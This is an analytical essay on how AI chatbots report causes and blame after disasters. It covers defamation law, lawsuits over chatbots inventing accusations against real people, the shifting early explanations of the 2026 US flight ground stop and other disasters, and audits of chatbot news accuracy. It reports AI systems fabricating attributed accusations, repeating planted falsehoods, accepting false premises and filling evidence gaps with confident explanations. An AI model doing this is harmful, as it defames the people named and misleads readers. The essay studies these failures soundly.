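In the first hours after a disaster, the people quoted are those with press officers, such as politicians, police forces and companies, who can put out a statement quickly. Workers who were on shift have usually been told not to talk, families are looking for their relatives, and some of those who know most are dead. A model that faithfully reports what everyone is saying will reproduce this imbalance, even if its wording is neutral.

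Coverage of the Hillsborough disaster shows the risk of this approach. The Sun printed the allegations against supporters as fact, while other papers attributed them. The Daily Express headline, "Police Accuse Drunken Fans", accurately reported what police were saying but spread the same falsehood. The attribution helps only readers who know that the police had their own conduct to defend.

When a model attributes a claim, it should name the speaker and state whether they saw the event or heard about it, what they have to lose, and whether anyone else has independently confirmed the claim. If the speaker accuses a private individual without offering any evidence, it is often better to leave the accusation out, even if it has been widely reported. The model is making an editorial decision whether it includes the accusation or omits it.

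### Repeating an accusation in law

Attributing an accusation to someone else gives less protection against a defamation claim than many people expect. In the United States and England, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as liable as the person who first made it, and adding "allegedly" changes little. If a chatbot writes, "A union official says the engineer falsified the inspection," its developer would normally have to show that the engineer did falsify it, not merely that the official said so, to defend the statement as true.

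US law makes an exception for fair and accurate reports of official proceedings and documents, so a chatbot that summarises a legislative committee's findings is on much firmer legal ground than one that summarises posts on X. In *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), a federal appeals court went further and protected neutral reporting of a responsible organisation's charges against public figures, whatever the reporter believed. Many American courts have declined to follow it, and Pennsylvania's highest court rejected the idea in 2004. England's Defamation Act 2013 comes closer to a general rule. It provides a defence for statements on matters of public interest, and if the statement was an accurate and impartial account of a dispute involving the claimant, the court must disregard the publisher's failure to verify the claims.

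The law also depends on who is named. A US public official must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, while a private person usually needs to prove only negligence. Government bodies in both countries can't sue for libel over how they govern, which gives a developer a self-interested reason to have its model name the county rather than the engineer. In general, no one can sue for libel on behalf of the dead either. This leaves the people most exposed to a false verdict with the least protection, since early accounts of a crash often blame a pilot who died in it.

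Courts have only begun to apply defamation law to AI. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with him. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company. The judge found that the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and had not believed the claim, that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault, and that he was not entitled to damages.

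Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger claim to real losses. It sued Google in 2025 because an AI summary above the search results had falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over false statements that he had taken part in the Capitol riot of January 2021. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser, and in October he sued Google over other false accusations. By the end of 2025 no American court had awarded damages against a developer for what its chatbot wrote about someone.

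The Walters and Wolf River cases count against the idea that attribution makes an answer safe. In both cases, the system gave no verdict of its own, but it made up an accusation and attributed it to somebody with standing to make it. A model that reports who is blaming whom still has to identify both correctly, and an invented attribution is probably more convincing than an invented opinion.

The Georgia ruling may not help a developer much after a disaster either. It concerned one sceptical reader in a private conversation, and a trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts. Grok replies in public, where many frightened or angry people may be reading. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg temporarily barred xAI from repeating Grok's false claim that Campact, a German campaign group, was living off taxpayers' money. Grok had posted the claim from its own account on X, and the court held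 xAI responsible.

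## How well first accounts of a cause hold up

A chatbot that discusses causes in the first days after a disaster has to rely on first accounts, whether it gives its own verdict or attributes one to somebody else. If officials and reporters usually identify the cause within a day, a chatbot that declines to answer withholds something useful, but the case for waiting is much stronger if they are usually wrong. Nobody has measured how often early explanations of disasters are wrong, though particular cases show which kinds tend to hold up.

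The US flight stoppage of 13 November 2026 disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to CNA's *L3Harris blames router 'incompatibility' in US ground stop* (2026). Many people offered explanations within days, some blaming AI, and the head of the FAA gave Congress a detailed account eighteen days later.

### Friday: a communications fault

At 3:36 p.m. Eastern time, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told reporters there was "instability" in the radar and communications that controllers use for flights crossing the country. The FAA halted departures nationwide at 3:54 p.m., according to ABC News' *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026). At 4:16 p.m., Duffy posted that a communication issue was affecting all the air route traffic control centers, the regional facilities that direct high-altitude traffic. The ground stop ended at 8:15 p.m.

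Duffy could have known this much because controllers were reporting it. He was right about the kind of failure but slightly wrong about its extent, since the FAA later counted 17 of the 22 centers. But in Scripps News' *FAA lifts hours-long ground stop that stemmed from communications problems* (2026), officials called the communications problem the "root cause", which described what controllers were experiencing without explaining why it happened.

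People began to suspect AI the same afternoon. Three days earlier, the FAA had extended an AI tool called SMART to the airspace of all 22 centers. Tangermann (2026), in *Entire US Airspace Shut Down*, pointed out the timing and quoted Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, who said "We're looking at that" when a reporter asked about the tool. Mullin would not rule out an AI mishap or a cyberattack, according to Loving (2026), in *Homeland Secretary Assures FAA Crisis Is ‘Not Another 9/11’*. That was reasonable, since he didn't yet know the cause. He also said that day that nothing indicated a link to SMART.

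The timing was weak evidence. If the FAA makes one notable national change a month, a failure on a random day has about a 10% chance of falling within three days after one. People looking for a coincidence after a failure can also choose from many kinds of change.

Air Space Intelligence, the company behind SMART, denied any connection within hours. It knew its own product, but it had an obvious interest in the answer and may not have known what was wrong with the network. The tool's design was better evidence. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) explains that specialists near Washington use SMART to analyse weather and traffic. They send recommendations to the FAA's command center, which passes them to controllers for consideration. A mistake by such a tool would be more likely to produce a bad route than to make a radar feed fail.

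Three other explanations came out around the time the stop ended. Duffy blamed old technology. Unnamed sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot, a crash and the outage (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). Mullin told a joint White House press conference that the trouble appeared to come from new equipment, according to Raw Story's *'Wasn't supposed to tell the truth'* (2026).

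The explanations involving an update and new equipment turned out to be close, although later accounts describe a flood of messages, not a reboot. They also had a precedent in the previous nationwide stop, in January 2023, which followed contractors' unintentional deletion of files while working on a database.

### Saturday to Monday: two sites and an unnamed expert

Political Wire's *'Root Cause' of Nationwide Ground Stop Is Unknown* (2026) quotes CNBC's report that routers and networking equipment appeared to be involved but that nobody had established a definitive cause. Duffy accused L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, of "incompetence" while the company and the FAA were still looking for the root cause.

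The FAA then released a more detailed statement, which the aviation publisher Halldale published on 16 November as *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). According to the statement, about 1,000 connection attempts had hit the network every four to five seconds and destabilised older equipment. Investigators had traced excess traffic to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network stabilised when L3Harris blocked both sites.

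The strongest evidence from the first three days is that the trouble stopped when engineers removed the suspected source, which came close to running the counterfactual test on the real system. It did not explain why the traffic began or why a fault at two remote sites could spread so far. The FAA said it was still looking for the root cause and had no indication of a cyberattack.

The agency was less careful about policy. It attributed the instability to its legacy network and "not its modernization efforts", although the contractor had been installing a modern router at one of the two sites. The flood might not have happened without the new router, and might have done little harm without the old equipment. The government was asking for money to replace the old equipment, so it had a reason to mention only that equipment.

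Mullin went on Fox News on Monday night, when the trace to the two sites was already public. Host Sean Hannity asked him whether people were right to suspect AI of causing the stoppage and several other recent outages. Mullin answered that "one guy in the tech industry" had told him that AI programs were working too fast for older systems and that each automatic fix caused further changes. "That kind of makes sense to me," he added, as quoted by Tangermann (2026) in *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI*. Duffy called the situation a "head-scratcher", according to Carter (2026) in *Mullin says expert blamed AI for outages as Duffy calls situation ‘head-scratcher’*.

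Mullin's department had access to far better information than this. He didn't name the man or indicate that the man had seen any data from the FAA's network. So the same official gave a roughly correct account soon after the failure and a much worse one on Monday. Accounts don't always improve with time, and readers can't tell much from a speaker's rank about the evidence behind a particular remark.

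Some sceptics of the AI theory had no better evidence for their own theories. In a blog post from 17 November, *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop*, Greenwood (2026) judged it unlikely, on the evidence available then, that AI had directly caused the stoppage. That judgement has held up well. But Greenwood thought DOGE's cuts and the loss of experienced staff were a more likely cause, and nobody had shown which missing employee would have prevented the flood.

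Reporters collected Grok's answers after the Texas flood, but nobody seems to have done the same for the stoppage, so it isn't clear how chatbots handled the AI theory. A chatbot searching on Monday night could have found both the FAA's statement and Mullin's interview. If it relied on the most recent page, it would have replaced a good account with a bad one.

### The testimony of 1 December

On 20 November, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford expected officials to announce the root cause of the outage that week (Gunn, 2026, *FAA to announce root cause of outage that led ground stoppage*). Bedford did not give the detailed explanation until 1 December, when he testified to a House committee.

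MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives FAA leader Bedford's account. Technicians first tried to install the router at El Dorado on 21 October and failed. They tried again on 13 November, but a flaw in the fibre-optic line kept the device from configuring itself properly. The technician "ultimately forced it through", Bedford testified. This started a flood of signals on a backup copper line, and the signals spread across the network to the regional centers.

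In a statement the day before, L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, "compounded after a recent copper-to-fiber upgrade of a telecom circuit". The company did not mention a failed first attempt or a technician who forced the installation. HPE, the technology company that made the new device, said the device had worked exactly as configured. Burke (2026) reports in *L3Harris Technologies* that HPE also denied the device was a router.

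Each organisation stressed a condition that somebody else was responsible for. The contractor pointed to the hardware, the manufacturer to the configuration and the FAA to the installation. Duffy and President Trump pointed to the age of the whole system, and Duffy had nearly doubled his funding request for the FAA, to $50 billion. These explanations conflict less than they appear to, because the forced installation, the flawed line, the bad interaction between devices and the old equipment may all have been necessary for the failure. Bedford said that three elements had combined to expose a "design flaw" that neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed. According to Burke, 68 similar devices had been installed without problems, so the new hardware alone was not enough.

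Even this account may change. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) calls the bad installation only the "preliminary root cause". Bedford's agency oversees the network and hired the contractor, so he isn't a neutral judge, and the technician's version isn't public. Three weeks after the stoppage, questions about the role of the organisations behind the immediate cause were still open: whether a supervisor approved the second attempt, why it took place on a busy Friday afternoon, and whether the procedure required technicians to stop when a device failed to configure.

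### Three finished investigations

Investigators have reported on three other disasters that drew many early explanations. The NTSB determined the probable cause of the January 2025 helicopter collision in Washington almost exactly a year later. It took nearly twenty months to do the same for the container ship *Dali*, which hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore on 26 March 2024, causing a collapse that killed six road workers. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. The Spanish government reported after seven weeks, and a European expert panel issued its final report in March 2026, about eleven months after the blackout.

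| Claim | Speaker | Time elapsed | Evidence then | Final finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington: diversity hiring at the FAA may have been to blame | President Trump | Next day | None given; he cited "common sense" | Not among the causes |
| Washington: one controller was doing two jobs | An internal FAA report, which The New York Times obtained | Next day | Staffing records | Right, as one of several causes |
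| Washington: the helicopter was too high | President Trump | Two days | Flight-tracking data | Right, but it may have been partly due to altimeter errors |
| Baltimore: the ship lost power | Maryland officials | Hours | A distress call, and video of the ship's lights going out | Right |
| Baltimore: someone had hacked the ship | Andrew Tate, an online influencer | Hours | None beyond the same video | Wrong; a loose wire cut the power |
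| Baltimore: dirty fuel stopped the engines | Shipping experts and press reports | One to two days | Dirty fuel is a known cause of power loss on ships | Wrong; tests found no problem with the fuel |
| Iberia: a rare atmospheric phenomenon shook the power lines | A statement attributed to Portugal's grid operator, which denied issuing it | Hours | None | Wrong |
| Iberia: a cyberattack was the likely cause | Juanma Moreno, president of Andalusia | Hours | The size of the failure, and advice from a regional cybersecurity centre | Investigators found no sign of one |
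| Iberia: generators in south-west Spain disconnected just before the collapse | Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator | Next day | Measurements from the grid | Broadly right, but rising voltage had made them disconnect |
| Iberia: the grid relied too heavily on solar power | Commentators and opposition politicians | One to two days | Solar plants were supplying more than half of Spain's power | Partly right; the grid had too little voltage control, for which conventional plants and the operator shared responsibility |

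These ten claims are well-known examples, not a random sample, so the proportion that proved right doesn't show how reliable first accounts are in general. Each claim that proved right rested on a fact recorded before anyone asked for an explanation. The *Dali*'s pilot had reported losing control, which gave police time to stop traffic going onto the bridge. Red Eléctrica's instruments had timed the loss of generation to fractions of a second. The staffing record for the tower existed before the collision.

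The dirty-fuel theory is the most instructive mistake because it came from people who understood ships. The ship's lights had gone out and come back on. Bad fuel can cause that, but several electrical faults would explain it equally well, and nobody had yet tested the fuel. An expert's statement about what commonly causes such a failure is a starting estimate, and a chatbot should not report it as a finding about the ship.

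Several of the correct claims were much less complete than they sounded. The claim that the ship lost power, for example, didn't explain why, which left a lot of room for error. The NTSB eventually found that a label on a signal wire had kept it from being fully inserted into its terminal, causing the first blackout, and that the crew had been using the wrong kind of pump to supply fuel to the generators, which led to the second. In September 2024, the US Justice Department sued the ship's owner and manager, alleging that they had neglected heavy vibrations that could damage the electrical system. The companies settled the following month for about $102 million, a year before the NTSB's vote.

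In the Washington case, the NTSB put the FAA first among the causes, finding that the agency had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path and had failed to act on warnings about the danger. A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet could pass as little as 75 feet below a jet landing on that runway. The Board also faulted heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. A chatbot that on 30 January named the controller's workload as the cause would have identified a real factor but missed the one the Board considered more basic.

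### Are physical causes found sooner?

The cases mostly support the idea that investigators identify immediate physical causes before organisational ones. Maryland officials knew about the ship's power loss within hours. A year later, the NTSB reported that nobody had properly assessed the bridge's vulnerability to large ships, and that its risk of collapse from a collision was almost 30 times the accepted threshold for critical bridges. After the Washington collision, the helicopter's approximate height was public within two days. Investigators reported the number of past near misses after six weeks, and found after a year that the FAA's failure to act on them was a cause.

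The physical sequence of Spain's blackout is now fairly clear. Voltage rose too high, generators disconnected to protect themselves, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher still. The argument over responsibility lasted longer. In its June 2025 report, the government faulted the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, for scheduling too few plants that could control voltage, and power companies whose plants had not absorbed enough of the excess. Red Eléctrica and the companies then blamed each other.

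Physical causes also come in layers, and the deeper ones can be slow to find. It took hours to learn that the *Dali* had lost power, but the loose wire took longer to find because it was one of thousands of connections. An organisational fact can come out quickly if there is a record of it, as with the controller's double duty, but showing that it made a difference usually takes longer.

Some of the delay also arises because investigators normally reconstruct the sequence of events before asking why the safeguards failed. Organisational causes therefore tend to come later, even when the evidence for them was available from the start. Whether they appear at all depends partly on the method. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) compared eight Swedish accident investigation manuals and argued that the accident model behind a manual shapes which causes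 investigators look for, and therefore which ones they find. A final report can omit an early claim about management because nobody investigated it.

### Sabotage, personal fault and policy

Claims of sabotage held up poorly in the stoppage, in Baltimore and in Spain. People often infer an attack from the size of a failure, even though accidents can be just as large.

Suppose 2 in 100 big infrastructure failures are attacks. If the size of a failure fits an attack and an accident equally well, learning the size leaves the chance at 2%. Now suppose investigators find malicious software on the control system, and that they would find it after 90% of attacks and after 1% of accidents. The chance becomes:

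(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.65

The numbers are invented, but they show that an early claim of sabotage needs evidence that would be surprising if the failure were an accident.

Governments sometimes have that evidence within a day. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 crashed near Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing 176 people. Iranian officials blamed a technical fault. On 9 January Justin Trudeau, Canada's prime minister, said that intelligence from several sources indicated an Iranian missile, and on 11 January Iran admitted that its forces had shot the aircraft down by mistake. The early claim of an attack was right about the missile, and the explanation of a technical fault came from the country responsible. A chatbot that always dismissed early claims of an attack would have wrongly favoured Iran's explanation until Iran's admission.

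Early claims that a particular person was at fault have a similarly mixed record. After the Washington collision, thousands of posts named a transgender National Guard pilot as the person flying the helicopter. The pilot had not been on board and had to publish a video to prove it. But two days after Germanwings Flight 9525 crashed in the French Alps in March 2015, a French prosecutor announced that the co-pilot had locked the captain out and deliberately flown into the mountains. Investigators reached the same conclusion in their final report a year later. The prosecutor had the cockpit recording, which included the captain's attempts to get back in and the co-pilot's steady breathing. The published evidence on Air India Flight 171 was much weaker because it showed that the fuel switches had moved but not who had moved them.

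Claims of policy failure are harder to judge, because inquiries often neither confirm nor refute them. The NTSB did not list diversity hiring among the causes of the Washington collision, and nobody has produced evidence that it played a part, which counts strongly against Trump's suggestion. The published explanations of the flight stoppage don't address whether staff cuts contributed, so there isn't enough evidence to call that claim false. Policy claims also tend to be partly right, as the one about solar power in Spain was. Under the rules at the time, most solar and wind plants did not adjust their output to help control the voltage. But the conventional plants that were supposed to do so also fell short, and the operator could have scheduled more of them.

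Early claims of sabotage or personal fault appear less reliable than early physical accounts partly because people make them without access to the evidence, while the first physical accounts usually come from controllers, crews or engineers who were watching the system. The type of claim therefore matters less than this difference suggests. To separate the effect of access from that of claim type, researchers would have to compare physical and personal claims by speakers with equally good access.

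### Evidence from larger samples

The NTSB's preliminary reports normally leave out the cause, so comparing them with its final reports can't show how often early explanations are wrong. It could show how often the NTSB corrects other details, such as a time, an altitude or a sequence of events.

Some evidence comes from rumours during breaking news. Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues had journalists classify 330 Twitter conversations about rumours from nine news events, including the Germanwings crash (*Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media by Looking at Conversational Threads*, 2016). The journalists judged 159 of the rumours true and 68 false, and couldn't verify the other 103. False rumours took much longer to resolve than true ones.

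Of the rumours that the journalists could settle, 30% were false. The share for all 330 could be anywhere from 21%, if every unverified rumour was true, to 52%, if every one was false. Most of the rumours were about details such as the number of gunmen or the identity of a victim, which are easier to check than a cause. Claims about causes could well be false more often, and more of them would stay unresolved.

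Medicine allows a closer comparison between early and later judgements of cause, because an autopsy sometimes shows that a doctor's diagnosis was wrong. *Changes in Rates of Autopsy-Detected Diagnostic Errors Over Time* (Shojania et al., 2003) reviewed 53 series of autopsies. In the median series, doctors had missed a major diagnosis involving the main cause of death in 23.5% of cases. These doctors had examined their patients, so they were better placed than most people who explain a disaster on its first day. However, hospitals are more likely to perform an autopsy when the diagnosis is in doubt, which raises the error rate.

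These two figures make it implausible that the error rate of early explanations of disasters is close to zero, even among informed people, but neither figure is an estimate of that rate.

### Do rapid climate results survive review?

Weather attribution should be easier to check, because World Weather Attribution gives a numerical answer early and has later published 26 of its rapid studies in journals. Its best-known results changed little:

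- **Siberian heat, 2020.** The rapid study and the journal article both found that warming had made the prolonged heat at least 600 times more likely.
- **Floods in Germany and Belgium, 2021.** Both versions found that warming had made the heaviest one-day rainfall 3% to 19% more intense and between 1.2 and 9 times more likely.
- **Heat in western North America, 2021.** Both versions found that the heat would have been at least 150 times rarer without warming.

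These matches support the rapid method, but less strongly than independent checks would, because the same researchers usually wrote both versions, with the same models and mostly the same data. A match means that reviewers found no error serious enough to change the headline number, but an independent team might still get a different one.

*Anthropogenic Contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave* (Bercos-Hickey et al., 2022) provides an independent estimate for the heat in North America. It used the storyline approach and found that human activities had made the event about 1°C hotter, while World Weather Attribution had estimated about 2°C. The two teams agreed that warming had made the heat worse, but their estimates differed much more than those in the rapid study and its reviewed version. Part of the difference comes from method, because the storyline approach holds the weather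 pattern fixed.

Someone could compare all 26 pairs fairly quickly, recording the best estimate and range in each version and whether the verbal conclusion had changed. If none of the 26 conclusions had changed, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 11%, the upper end of a 95% confidence range. That figure would apply only to studies like these 26, because the group may have been more likely to submit its clearer or more important results, and reviewers would not have seen any weak studies it didn't submit. A better test would have outside scientists reanalyse a random sample of all the rapid studies, including those that found no effect or gave no number.

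### How to measure the error rate

No one has measured how often early claims about the cause of an accident or infrastructure failure turn out to be wrong, either overall or for claims made by officials or by chatbots. A study could measure all three rates, but researchers would have to choose the events before knowing whether the early explanations held up. People remember the spectacular mistakes, so a collection of famous cases will make early accounts look less reliable than they are.

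Researchers could study every transport accident to which the NTSB sends a go-team over five years, along with power and communications failures above a fixed size. They would save news reports, official statements and chatbot answers from one day, one week and one month after each event. For each claim, they would record who made it, what evidence that speaker had, and whether it concerned a physical fault, sabotage, a person or a policy. When the final report came out, coders who didn't know who made each claim or when would mark it as confirmed, partly right, contradicted or never examined. Unexamined claims should be counted separately, because leaving them out would make the kinds of claim that inquiries tend to ignore look better supported than they are.

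If the true error rate of early claims were about 30%, measuring it to within five percentage points would take about 320 independent claims. Claims about one disaster aren't independent, because reporters repeat the same officials. With ten claims per event and a moderate correlation of 0.2 between them, the study would need about 900 claims from 90 events. Researchers would also have to wait for the final reports, many of which take more than a year. But they could start saving early claims now, including chatbot answers, which nobody can reliably reconstruct later.

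## How reliable AI systems are on events a few days old

To report who blames whom for a disaster, a chatbot only has to find what people have published and attribute it correctly. To estimate how likely each cause is, or to identify the decisions that mattered, it must also weigh rival explanations and recognise when the evidence is too thin to choose between them. Researchers have tested all three abilities, though rarely on disasters. Current systems are much better at finding published facts than at recognising when they have too little evidence to reach a conclusion.

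### Finding what has been published

Chatbots have become good at looking up details in the day's news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions over two weeks in February 2026. The questions came from same-day BBC stories in six languages and asked for details such as the host city of a round of peace talks. Each question had five possible answers. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, and three other chatbots also scored above 90%. The best systems scored about 60% on a similar test in 2022.

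The test gave five possible answers to each question, which real users don't do. When the researchers repeated it on one day's questions without the options, average accuracy fell from about 87% to about 71%. The BBC stories are also easier to find than a county newspaper's report on a flooded camp. Chatbots do worse on more contested subjects. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error.

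In the largest audit by journalists, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rate 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sourcing, and significant inaccuracies in 20%. The EBU hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis but doesn't seem to have published another round.

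One of the questions chatbots answered worst in the EBU's audit was how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. About two months after the earthquake, 47% of their answers had significant problems, not counting problems with sourcing. The figure was 46% for "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" but only 16% for "Why were NASA astronauts stuck in space?", so a question that begins with "why" isn't necessarily hard. Reporters had explained the astronauts' broken spacecraft months earlier, and the explanation hadn't changed.

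In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported 39 major errors that it had found over five months by asking chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Some chatbots gave misinformation even after the charity had published fact-checks. The fact-checkers chose subjects on which a chatbot was likely to go wrong, so this count isn't an error rate. In a separate project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were reliable, and none repeated the main falsehoods behind some of the more sensitive questions, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current.

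NewsGuard, the ratings company, tests chatbots only on false claims. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) explains that NewsGuard asks each chatbot about each of ten false claims in three ways: with a neutral question, with a question that assumes the claim is true, and with a prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of answers repeating the false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the rate was still more than 28% in January 2026.

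NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports better results from a newer test. NPR, a US broadcaster, and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and did better than ordinary search results. The test left out the prompts designed to get round safeguards, so the improvement since January may be smaller than it looks.

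These audits are fairly strong evidence that chatbots can usually find a published fact, though companies have since replaced many of the models tested. They are much weaker evidence of how well chatbots answer questions about causes. Suzgun and colleagues asked about details a BBC reporter had already established, and NewsGuard asked about claims somebody had already disproved. In the first week after a disaster, most claims about its cause have been neither established nor disproved.

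### How answers go wrong

Most of the mistakes chatbots make about same-day news come from search. Suzgun and colleagues classified 1,497 errors and found that in 39% of them the chatbot had failed to find relevant material. In another 33%, it had found a page on the right subject but with different details, and answered from that. When a chatbot did find the right page, it nearly always extracted the right answer.

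Better search helps only if an accurate page exists. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the best score on a fact-checking test rose from 0.27 to 0.90, out of a possible 1, when researchers gave the models summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles. Those summaries were available because PolitiFact's staff had already checked the claims. A search engine can't find the cause of a bridge collapse the next day, because the inspection hasn't taken place yet.

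Early sources can also be wrong. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, describe posts from the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran that falsely claimed flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes secretly flying to Iran. The Telegraph and another established news outlet repeated the story. Six days after the claim first appeared, six of 11 chatbots presented it as fact. Preferring reputable sources would not have prevented this error. To disprove the claim, NewsGuard had to check the flight numbers and contact the tracking company.

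Fake pictures cause similar trouble. Full Fact's *What’s the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated material now makes up nearly a quarter of what the charity checks. In 2025 the charity ran stills from misleading videos through Google Lens, including footage that supposedly showed the Air India crash. *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) reports that Google's AI summaries misjudged at least ten of the clips.

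NewsGuard blamed part of the increase in 2025 on networks, including Russian ones, that fill obscure websites with false stories for chatbots to find. Chatbots seem to have become more resistant to such stories since then. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, outlets aligned with the Kremlin said that Ukraine had done it. NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all of them rejected the premise. This is one of the few published tests that involve blame for recent destruction. The result is encouraging, but NewsGuard had already written a fact-check by mid-July. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, which found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

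When the sources leave a gap, a model may fill it with whatever usually happens in such cases. A BBC journalist who reviewed a Gemini answer for the EBU complained that it tried "to fill the gap with explanation" instead of stating "we don't know". In another answer, Copilot wrongly linked two real events, implying that Elon Musk had resigned as a presidential adviser because of the argument over whether he had given a Nazi salute. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) warns that even models given sources may make confident claims that go beyond what those sources support. A model that has learned that dirty fuel often stops ships' engines could easily have included dirty fuel as a cause in an account of the *Dali*'s power loss.

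Chatbots also tend to accept false premises in questions. Suzgun and colleagues tested this by changing one detail in questions about real news. One question credited the Heritage Foundation with a statistic that another organisation had produced. The sixth answer option was that there was not enough information. The researchers measured how often each chatbot noticed the false premise and how often its final answer was right.

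| Chatbot | Noticed the false premise | Gave a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

All four chatbots had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. Choosing at random would have given about 17% on the misleading questions, so GPT-5 did hardly better than chance on them. The researchers used only 100 English questions per chatbot and designed them to mislead, so ordinary users' mistakes would probably mislead the chatbots less. Newer models may also do better. But people who ask about the cause of a disaster often name the cause they suspect, and a question like "How did the staff cuts lead to the deaths?" assumes more than one that misattributes a statistic.

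Accuracy also varies by language. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, it was 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in the other five languages. Chatbots answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The gap arose partly because the Hindi stories were more often local. The causes of a disaster are often local too, and after a dam failure in northern India, reports about who ran the dam and who inspected it might appear only in the Hindi press.

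In countries without a free press, local sources may make AI systems less reliable. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) found failure rates above 50% for questions in Russian and Chinese, counting refusals as failures. NPR describes a study in Nature in which models were more positive about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese than in English, with a similar pattern in other countries without free media. If this pattern holds for disasters, people hit by one in such a country may get a kinder account of their government's part in it than foreigners do.

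For questions about cause, the shortage of good early evidence is probably the worst of these problems, because no change to the chatbot can fix it. The chatbot's habit of filling gaps makes it worse. A claim that a budget cut killed someone depends on a series of steps, most of which nobody has investigated in the first week, and readers of a fluent answer can't tell which steps lack evidence. Agreeing with the question's premise is nearly as serious, since it lets the user decide who gets blamed. Planted stories matter less for most floods and power cuts, but they could matter a great deal when a government may be responsible, as Iran was for shooting down Flight 752.

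### Weighing rival explanations

A chatbot given several relevant articles still has to decide which explanation they best support. *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested this with news stories from 2016 to 2025. For each topic, the systems received about 20 documents, some of them irrelevant, and had to pick the direct causes of an event from four options. An answer that included any wrong cause scored nothing. The winning system scored 0.95 out of 1. GPT-4, a much older model used without special preparation, had scored about 0.69 on a sample of the questions.

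This suggests that a well-designed system can tell causes from background in a set of news reports. But the organisers also took the correct answers from the news, with people checking them, so a system could get full marks for repeating an early explanation that an inquiry later rejected. The human judges also often disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

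The competition also rewards systems for naming the immediate cause. For a severe flood, for example, the organisers want "heavy rainfall" as the answer and treat global warming as background. This rule is reasonable for a competition, but a chatbot trained to follow it might also learn to leave out the evacuation plan and the floodplain permits.

Other tests of causal reasoning give a model no way to answer that the cause hasn't been investigated yet. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reproduces the instructions for one in which a model rates the link between two events from 0 to 100. A score above 80 means the first event was "definitely responsible" for the second, 50 to 80 means it might have been, and anything lower means it definitely wasn't a cause.

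Software failures make a better test of rival explanations, because engineers can usually find the faulty code. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), several AI agents examined the same evidence with different methods, while another agent separately checked the cause suspected by the person who reported the fault. Across 12 industrial incidents, this arrangement ranked the faulty file among its top three suspects ten times, compared with eight for a single agent. With so few incidents, that difference could easily be luck. Checking the reported suspicion separately is still a good idea, and a chatbot could do the same by searching first for what happened and then for evidence about the cause the user suspects.

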